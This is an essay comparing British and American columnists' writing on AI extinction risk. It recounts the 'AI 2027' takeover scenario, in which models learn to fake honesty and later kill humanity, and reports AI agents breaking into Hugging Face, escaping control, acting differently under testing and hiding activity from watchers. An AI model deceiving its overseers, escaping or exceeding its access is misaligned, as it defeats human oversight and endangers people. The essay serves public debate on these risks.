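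In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, the philosopher Sasha Mudd asks why people who hear that everyone might die do so little about it. Mudd borrows an idea from Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima that human beings could now produce far more than they could imagine, a difference he called the "Promethean gap". Mudd writes that people can imagine one dead child, but a thousand become a statistic. A photograph can show a ruined city but not the extinction of humanity. People can picture nuclear war as mushroom clouds and pandemics as hospitals and morgues, but loss of control over a superintelligence is described in terms of probabilities and alignment failures.

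The people accelerating AI have no such trouble picturing what they hope for, including the end of disease, life on other planets and minds uploaded to computers. People like the investor Marc Andreessen believe that delay itself causes preventable deaths. Mudd thinks that these two ways of imagining the future are incompatible, and that the optimistic one is much more vivid.

Her explanation is better than Emma Brockes's remark in April about "a failure of imagination", because it gives a reason for the failure. But it would explain indifference to an imaginary danger equally well, so readers still need other reasons to think this one is real. Vivid pictures are not enough to produce restraint either, since people had seen photographs of Hiroshima long before governments agreed to limit nuclear tests.

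In his newsletter piece *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, Craig Oliver (2026), David Cameron's former director of communications, describes trainers at his gym who asked him whether the world was really ending, decided within thirty seconds that it was not, and told him to work on his shoulder presses. He compares their lack of concern to the way people usually remember the millennium bug, which he reported on for two years. He writes that people remember that nothing happened and forget the thousands who had spent two years fixing dates in computer programs.

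The millennium bug complicates the Guardian review's list of failed predictions, because a warning that people act on will often look false afterwards. That does not fully vindicate the warning about the bug, since some countries that did far less to fix it also had little trouble. Similarly, if AI development slowed and a decade passed without disaster, both sides would be convinced that they had been right.

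Oliver feared AI more than nuclear weapons because he thought nobody would be able to intervene as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when the Soviet officer decided that a report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. The attack on Hugging Face suggests a slightly different worry, because if Mitchell is right, OpenAI's staff could have stepped in at any point but were not watching. Companies can correct that now by employing people to watch. Oliver's fear would come true later if the systems worked too fast for a person to follow or learned to hide what they were doing.

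### The warnings of early December

The subject returned to the news on 24 November, when Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Five days later, the directors of the AI Security Institute sent Burnham their letter about AI that helps build its successors. Searches found no newspaper column about either the report or the letter.

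On Saturday 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, told the Doha Forum in Qatar that AI could advance beyond humanity's ability to control it. *MI6 Chief Warns Humanity Could Lose Control of Artificial Intelligence* (The Intellectualist, 2026), a newsletter article that drew on Sky News, reported that her agency and its partners were also watching for AI's use in chemical and biological weapons, autonomous weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. She also mentioned threats to cryptography. The same day, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though they saw no immediate danger to the public. Weekly columnists had no time to respond to either announcement that day.

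Ball's account of a story imposed by the industry explains Metreweli's alarm less easily. As far as anyone knows, she has no AI shares to sell, and her agency has its own sources. Some of her alarm may have come from the companies, since they know most about how they use AI in research. But British government staff at the institute also test the models themselves.

Metreweli proposed crisis hotlines with China, a more modest measure than Sobel's ban or Wolf's treaty. A hotline would not stop either country from building a superintelligence. But if agents escaped again, as they did in July, and attacked a Chinese power station, an American official could ring Beijing and say that nobody had ordered the attack. That could help, provided the official knew of the escape and Beijing had some reason to believe the call.

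## British and American columnists compared

Ezra Klein of the New York Times wrote about AI and extinction on 12 March 2023, more than two months before Jonathan Freedland did so in the Guardian. Klein (2023), in *This Changes Everything*, compared the moment to the early weeks of Covid, when lockdowns were clearly coming but "you sounded like a loon" if you told your family to stock up on toilet paper. That week he also recorded a podcast commentary, *My View on A.I.*, in which he said society might be in a brief pause before change became much faster than was safe.

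Klein later tended to treat AI as one political problem among several. In *‘Now Is the Time of Monsters’*, from early 2025, AI is one of four forces, alongside Donald Trump's second term, climate change and falling birth rates. In *The Future We Feared Is Already Here* (2026), Klein wrote that "what happens if?" had become "what happens now?", because AI was already writing its own code and behaving differently when it seemed to notice it was being tested.

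Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the same paper, had described AI research as an act of summoning, an idea Klein borrowed in March 2023. Douthat (2025) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, for his podcast in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. He wrote about AI again in a February 2026 column.

Kevin Roose, the New York Times's technology columnist, spent two hours in February 2023 talking to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told him that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. In March 2025, in "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready", he predicted that a company would soon say it had built AGI. Thomas Friedman, who mostly writes about foreign affairs, published "Our New Promethean Moment" in March 2023, after a former Microsoft executive showed him what GPT-4 could do. He wanted businesses, governments, teachers and moral philosophers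 to work out together how to manage AI.

All four write for one newspaper, so they are a narrow basis for any claim about American journalism. Rich Lowry, who edits the conservative magazine National Review and writes a syndicated column, is much more sceptical than they are.

### How AI might cause a catastrophe

In *Will AI destroy humanity?*, Lowry (2026) responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic by citing the plot of *The Terminator*, in which the computer Skynet gets control of America's nuclear weapons. He thought apocalyptic scenarios implausible, partly because people know how that film ends and are unlikely to be foolish enough to give an AI such weapons.

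Freedland's May 2023 column already contained a reply to Lowry's argument about Skynet, which does not apply to the story Freedland took from Eliezer Yudkowsky. In that story, an AI with only an internet connection gets people to build its weapon. Lowry was also writing two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without permission.

It is also unclear whether people will be as careful with weapons as Lowry expects. In March, Klein had described the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over a contract that barred the military from using Claude, the company's AI system, for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon decided these limits were intolerable.

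Lowry also called ChatGPT a souped-up version of Google that could get basic maths wrong. By then AI had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an achievement that the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman lists in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*. A system can solve difficult problems and still make silly mistakes, so those mistakes are poor evidence that it is harmless.

Kokotajlo gave Douthat a fuller account of why people might hand over power. In his scenario, AI automates programming and then AI research, and within perhaps a year it is better than people at everything. The company rewards its models for impressive research and trains them to be honest, but it can punish only the lies it catches, so the models learn to look honest. When researchers find signs of deception, the company chooses a quick fix that hides the problem.

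In the scenario, the models tell the president that they could transform the economy in one year, or in ten if the regulations stay. China is racing too, so the government creates special economic zones exempt from the regulations and puts AI into the armed forces. The AIs wait until they have enough "hard power" and then kill everyone. Douthat compared this to a gardener exterminating rabbits that made it slightly harder to grow carrots.

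Freedland described a weapon but didn't explain why people would let the AI get so far. Kokotajlo explained why, but gave little detail about how the killing would happen. When Douthat asked him about it, Kokotajlo told people to read "AI 2027".

Douthat doubted how fast the scenario would unfold more than how it would end. He argued that a superintelligence might design a factory to build robot plumbers, but it would still need land and supply chains, which people control. He expected it to take five to ten years to get factories everywhere. Kokotajlo replied that American car factories had switched to making bombers within a couple of years during the Second World War. That is a good precedent for what a government can do in a hurry, although those factories already had buildings, workers and suppliers.

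A delay of ten years would help only if people used it to discover that the models were deceiving them. Douthat also raised a more basic doubt, pointing out that an AI slightly better than an advertising agency at selling Coca-Cola would be impressive but could not take control of a democracy. Kokotajlo agreed that one has to judge case by case how much power a given skill would bring. His scenario depends on many such steps, so it is less likely than any one of them.

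### Whose testimony to trust

In Robert Shrimsley's comic column of June 2023, Skynet asks AI's inventors why they carried on. The American columnist Ezra Klein had been asking real developers the same question, having regularly spent time with them since moving to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2018. He wrote that when he pressed them, many said they felt responsible for bringing a new form of intelligence into the world, which sounded to him like the AI's point of view.

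Neither Ian Hogarth nor John Naughton mentions this motive when explaining why people build AI. But Klein's sources are anonymous, so readers cannot judge how many of them think this way. Douthat put a similar idea to Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who confirmed that some people in the industry think it wrong to care too much about whether humans survive. Kokotajlo thought it far more common to imagine people sipping margaritas while the machines did the work. Klein may therefore be overstating the number when he says "many".

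Klein considered whether his sources were "nuts". The keenest believers in cryptocurrencies had also been the people closest to the code. Klein rejected the comparison because people had always been looking for a use for cryptocurrencies, whereas AI was already predicting protein structures. That is a fair reason to take the technology seriously, but it does not make insiders good judges of extinction risk.

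Klein's best-known number came from a 2022 survey that asked AI experts how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10 per cent. Klein quoted the question in full, so his readers could see that it covered more than extinction. When the same survey asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route, the median was only 5 per cent. The answer to this broader question should have been at least as high, so the experts had probably not calculated the risk.

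In *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe*, Douthat (2026) acknowledged that he lacked inside knowledge because he cannot code and lives far from the Bay Area. He felt like a European in 1500 hearing about the Americas from explorers who needed money for their next voyage. Some of his informants expected AI to be another internet, others expected another Industrial Revolution, and a third group expected people to merge with the machines or be killed by them.

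Douthat noted that the middle view had turned out to be right about the Americas, which changed the world without changing the fundamentals of human existence. It looked that way from Spain, but disease and conquest killed most of the people already living in the Americas within about 150 years, so for them the apocalyptic forecast was much closer to the truth. Douthat casts his readers as the Europeans, but someone who fears superintelligence thinks humanity is in the position of the indigenous Americans.

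### What to do about it

Klein and Martin Wolf of the Financial Times both described the AI race in the spring of 2023 but drew different conclusions. Klein thought that society must adapt much faster or governments must make "a collective, enforceable decision" to slow AI down, and that even both might not be enough. He complained that fatalism made the race look inevitable and that people then used inevitability as an excuse to speed up. Two months later, Wolf predicted that the AI revolution would roll on.

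Klein quoted the AI safety researcher Katja Grace, who mocked developers for thinking they could build a god-machine and remake the world as a paradise while dismissing as delusional the idea that many people could coordinate. The two tasks differ, however, because a single company might build the machine, whereas one determined rival can ruin an agreement to stop. Klein did not say who would enforce his collective decision, so the criticism did not refute Wolf's pessimism.

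By the summer of 2026 the two men had nearly swapped positions. On 31 May, Klein published "We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands". According to a summary by Claude in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), he argued that the debate had focused almost entirely on preventing harm and neglected what AI could do for the public. Ten days later, Wolf called for a disarmament treaty between America and China.

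Klein wanted the government to control its own frontier model, subsidise computing power for universities and public agencies, and pay for new public datasets. He also wanted it to guarantee a market for AI that solved public problems, as it had for Covid vaccines in Operation Warp Speed. His examples of success included a new drug for pulmonary fibrosis and better detection of pancreatic cancer. He pointed out that AI could predict the shapes of proteins partly because taxpayers had supported the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, since the 1970s.

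Most of these proposals are compatible with Wolf's treaty, and clean data would help scientists even if nobody trained a larger model. The public frontier model is harder to reconcile with the treaty because it would add another competitor to the race. It might still be worth having, since the companies would find it harder to mislead civil servants who had built such a model.

### What the writer's own country can do

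Klein's column of 8 March 2026 is about a government with almost too much power over an AI company. After talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon collapsed, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a "supply chain risk" and said that no company doing business with the Pentagon could have any commercial activity with it. Klein wrote that this would destroy Anthropic, because Amazon and Nvidia could no longer deal with it. He doubted that Hegseth had the authority to do this, and noted that the armed forces were still using Claude in the Iran war.

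No British minister could do anything like this to an American company. Wolf addressed the treaty he proposed in June to America and China, with no obvious part for Britain. The British government can test models and publish its findings, but it needs the companies' cooperation, and Anthropic reportedly declined to submit its latest model for testing before release.

But American power does not necessarily make AI safer. Hegseth used it to punish a company for keeping restrictions on the use of its product. American columnists can reasonably ask how Washington should use its power, while British columnists first have to explain why anyone in Washington would listen to them. Columns that end by asking "the world" to agree may partly reflect Britain's lack of influence there.

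Bregman is more hopeful about smaller countries. He estimates that the United States has 74 per cent of the world's computing power, China 14 per cent and Europe less than 7 per cent. But the whole supply of advanced chips depends on lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML, and he thinks democracies could use such bottlenecks together. He also praises Britain's AI Security Institute as an early example of the expertise every serious country needs. He argues that a moratorium would just move data centres from California to Texas and then to Abu Dhabi. This objection is strong against a local ban but weaker against a treaty, especially since control of the lithography machines would help to enforce one.

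### How often they wrote about it

The table covers four of the British columnists who wrote about AI in 2023, three Americans, and Niall Ferguson, a British historian who writes mainly for American outlets. The first number in each cell is the number of columns that argue about AI catastrophe at length, which a column must do to count towards a recurring theme. A number after a plus sign is the number of columns that discuss it more briefly. Interviews and podcasts are not included.

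| Writer | Main outlet | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenan Malik | Observer | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Martin Wolf | Financial Times | 0 + 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 2 + 2 |
| John Naughton | Observer | 1 + 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 1 |
| Jonathan Freedland | Guardian | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ezra Klein | New York Times | 1 + 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 2 |
| Ross Douthat | New York Times | 0 + 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 1 |
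| Rich Lowry | Syndicated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Niall Ferguson | Bloomberg, then his newsletter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These counts are minimums, and a zero means only that the searches found nothing. They are probably more complete for Malik, who reposts his columns on his own website, and Wolf, whose columns the Irish Times reprints. The searches for American columns were narrower than those for British ones and did not systematically cover Friedman or Roose, so neither is in the table.

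Some classifications are also open to dispute. Wolf's column of January 2025 raised terrorism and mass murder as questions and ended with a war against thinking machines. If this counts as arguing at length, he has three full columns over two calendar years. Klein's second column of 2023 appears only in a list alongside his *This Isn't All Joe Biden's Fault*, with a one-line description about the old fear of "the machine you can't turn off". If the whole column is about that fear, it counts as a full column.

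By this count, American columnists did not write more columns about AI catastrophe than British columnists. The impression that they did must come mostly from something other than the number of columns.

### Podcasts, contacts and changes of subject

Podcasts are the most likely source of that impression. In October 2025 a Financial Times columnist gave one paragraph to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Klein interviewed Yudkowsky about it. *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, by the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport, quotes Yudkowsky's analogy from that interview, that people who put up a skyscraper on an ant heap are not trying to kill the ants. A long interview leaves time to explain why a machine might kill people without hating them, which is hard to do in one paragraph of a column.

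Klein has also interviewed people on the other side of the debate. In October 2026 he talked to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who thinks AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies that their history can serve as a guide. The episode's title, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), resembles Douthat's point about selling Coca-Cola. In March of that year, Klein interviewed a former AI policy adviser to the Trump White House for *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (2026).

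A columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer, writing in February 2026 about the jobs AI might destroy, said he had no space to explain the technology in depth and referred readers to Roose's explanation on a podcast. More space does not guarantee that extinction will come up, though, since Wolf and Paul Krugman recorded a whole conversation about AI in 2025 without mentioning it.

Contacts in the industry matter too. Derek Thompson, who wrote the book *Abundance* with Klein, had spoken to many people in AI in the weeks before Coxon resigned. He was therefore able to publish *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026), a long essay on fears within the laboratories, two days after the news broke. Timothy Garton Ash provides limited evidence of the same effect among British columnists, as his most detailed piece on AI catastrophe came from Silicon Valley. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters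 in London, so British columnists can meet worried researchers without travelling to California.

The presence of specialist technology columnists explains much less of the difference between the two countries. The Observer had Naughton and the Financial Times had John Thornhill. Naughton knew the subject well but mostly chose to write about corporations, so having a specialist columnist evidently does not guarantee columns about extinction.

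Using AI may make columnists more interested in it. Ezra Klein says that for years AI was like an intern who needed supervision, but that within six months it became part of his working day. The newsletter writer asator quotes this passage, probably from "Now Is the Time of Monsters", in *Ezra Klein und sein KI-Moment*. Emma Brockes of the Guardian had barely thought about AI before April 2026. However, writers who use AI daily mostly learn what it can do, and learn little about whether anyone could stop it.

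Columnists in both countries tend to change subject every week. Freedland wrote about AI catastrophe in May 2023 and then, as far as the searches show, went back to politics. Douthat admitted doing much the same. He told Kokotajlo that "AI 2027" had given him about two hours of dark thoughts, which he set aside because his job required him to care about tariffs and the new pope, and his children wanted things from him. Mudd's theory that people cannot imagine extinction may be unnecessary here, since a columnist can imagine it briefly and still have to write about something else.

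Party politics is a more plausible national difference. *New York* magazine's *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse* (2026) describes how Americans have forced an old argument among researchers into partisan terms. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is seen as a liberal, and Elon Musk as a Trump ally who wants to develop AI faster. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had described Amodei as part of a group of "committed leftists" and "doomers". An American columnist can therefore write about AI risk as part of the fight over Trump, which is constantly in the news. British parties had not divided over extinction risk this way, and left-wing columnists such as Freedland and Malik disagreed with each other about it.

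### Niall Ferguson, a British writer in American outlets

Ferguson was born in Glasgow and works at the Hoover Institution in California. His first column on the subject, *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them* (Ferguson, 2023), appeared in Bloomberg in April 2023. He thought a six-month pause was far too short, because arms control had taken decades and only partly worked. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union never stopped its research on biological weapons, despite the 1975 convention. He thought Yudkowsky's complete freeze was about as likely to succeed as the failed American plan of 1946 to put nuclear research under international control.

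He added that AI would be even harder to stop because private companies did most of the work. They had produced 32 significant machine-learning models in 2022, compared with three from universities, and private investment had reached $92 billion. But the pause letter concerned only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and very few companies could afford to train one. Governments would have had far fewer companies to deal with than one would expect from his figures.

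Ferguson then dropped the comparison with weapons and called large language models "inhuman intelligence", aliens that people were building on Earth. He took this idea from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, in which no civilisation can trust another, so each has to destroy the others before they destroy it. He had begun with Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone will die, but he ended with an argument about propaganda, a danger that comes from human misuse and doesn't require hostile AI. He thought that people would use language models to deceive and manipulate one another until humanity tore itself apart, and he expected a flood of deepfakes in the American election of 2024, which took place without a civil war.

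Meeting the industry's leaders had not made him trust their forecasts. Around 2016 he took part in a discussion with Sam Altman, who, as he recalls it, said that self-driving vehicles would make every truck driver in America redundant within five years. His scepticism shows that columnists can be close to the laboratories without adopting their beliefs.

By 23 September 2026 Ferguson was more worried about the machines themselves. In his newsletter, he asked five chatbots for the probability that AI would kill everyone within ten years. Grok's answer was about 2 per cent, Kimi's 1 to 5 per cent, Claude's well under 5 and ChatGPT's about 10. Gemini's answer gave no estimate of its own, only a range of researchers' views from near zero to above 50 per cent. Ferguson concluded that the models "admit" to a risk between below 10 and above 50 per cent. But no chatbot gave an estimate above 10,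 and the 50 came from Gemini's summary of researchers' views. Chatbots learn from what people have written, so their answers add little to the surveys.

He is more convincing when he separates the warnings from the evidence. He dismissed Coxon with the remark that "a lot of young Brits are like that these days", and joked that predictions of doom used to excite investors as long as those investors also expected billions. But he thought recent evidence of what the models do in pursuit of a goal was "truly mind-blowing" and the real reason Anthropic wanted to slow down.

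Sacks's explanation, as Ferguson reports it, was less flattering. He thought that Amodei and Altman wanted to form a cartel and feared enormous liability if their models enabled a major cyberattack. If Sacks was right about liability, that fear was already making companies more cautious, which is roughly what Wolf had hoped for in June.

Ferguson also shows that a columnist's influence is only loosely tied to nationality. He writes mostly about Washington, for Americans, but Wolf took the diagnosis behind his treaty from Ferguson's working paper, so British readers of the Financial Times met Ferguson's argument in Wolf's column.

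### Complaints that the press neglected the danger

In an essay with figures up to May 2026, Bregman accused the left of treating AI as the right had once treated climate change, and said journalists deserved much of the blame. His main example was the coverage of Mythos, Anthropic's hacking model. He wrote that no major news site had it on the front page the day the company announced it, and that the Guardian gave more prominence to a *Vogue* cover with Anna Wintour and Meryl Streep.

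One day's front pages are weak evidence of neglect, because readers often need a few days to see why a technical announcement matters. The Financial Times had published an opinion piece about Mythos by 14 April. In March 2023 the New York Times published both Klein's warning and the linguist Noam Chomsky's dismissal of ChatGPT, which is Bregman's first example of denial.

Bregman's complaint does fit some of the British columns. Naughton used the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Bregman criticised, and Malik judged the danger by the weaknesses of the chatbots he had seen. Bregman argued that such critics kept raising the standard for AI each time it met the last one. He cited the research group METR's measurements of the longest programming task an AI could complete, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. That time rose from 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and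 12 hours in early 2026.

Bregman also corrected the MIT figure that commentators had used to argue that the boom was ending. The 95 per cent of companies with no return on AI included the 80 per cent that had never run a trial. Among those that had used AI, about a quarter succeeded within six months. This is useful for assessing claims about a bubble, but it is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

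The writer in The Spectator Australia made a similar complaint on 4 September 2026, after a Russian drone chose its own target in Ukraine. In an "unscientific count" of that weekend's press, the writer found 156 articles about hosepipe bans and at least 15 editorials on climate change, but only a few paragraphs in a few places about the drone. The writer did not count articles about AI in general, so the count compares coverage of one incident with coverage of entire subjects.

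The proposed explanation is that climate change gives readers small jobs to do, such as recycling or insulating the loft, while superintelligence does not. Yet Coxon's post four days later drew enormous attention, although it gave readers nothing to do either. The writer also drew a comparison with February 2020, and Klein had made much the same comparison three and a half years earlier.

Both complaints rely on newspaper reporting. The drone story came from the New York Times, as did Bregman's account of David Relman, a Stanford biosecurity expert whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot. The chatbot explained how to make a pathogen resistant to treatment and how to release it on public transport, and Relman had to go for a walk to calm down. Newspapers had reported these stories, so the complaints are better directed at the editors and columnists who did not follow them up.

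Other writers thought there was already too much coverage of AI risk. The American site Talking Points Memo, in *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse*, described readers as "flooded" with articles about the threat. In the same month as Bregman's latest figures, Klein complained that the public debate was almost entirely about harm. Ball complained that autumn about how much coverage Coxon had received. These complaints need not contradict one another, because a New York Times reader could easily have seen much more about AI risk than someone who read only a British paper. "Harm" also includes lost jobs and surveillance, so a debate about harm could include very little about extinction.

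In the academic study *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about the industry's products, announcements or initiatives, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. This supports Ball's suspicion that companies set the agenda, though in 2018 they were mostly selling useful products, not predicting human extinction.

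Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins (2023), in *What they're not telling you about ChatGPT*, studied several hundred British headlines about AI from the first five months of 2023 and found that impending danger was a prominent theme. The subject was therefore already in the news when the first columns appeared. Both studies predate the complaints of 2026, and neither is about columnists. Testing The Spectator Australia's complaint would require searching a full newspaper archive for that summer and counting both the articles on AI and those on hosepipes.
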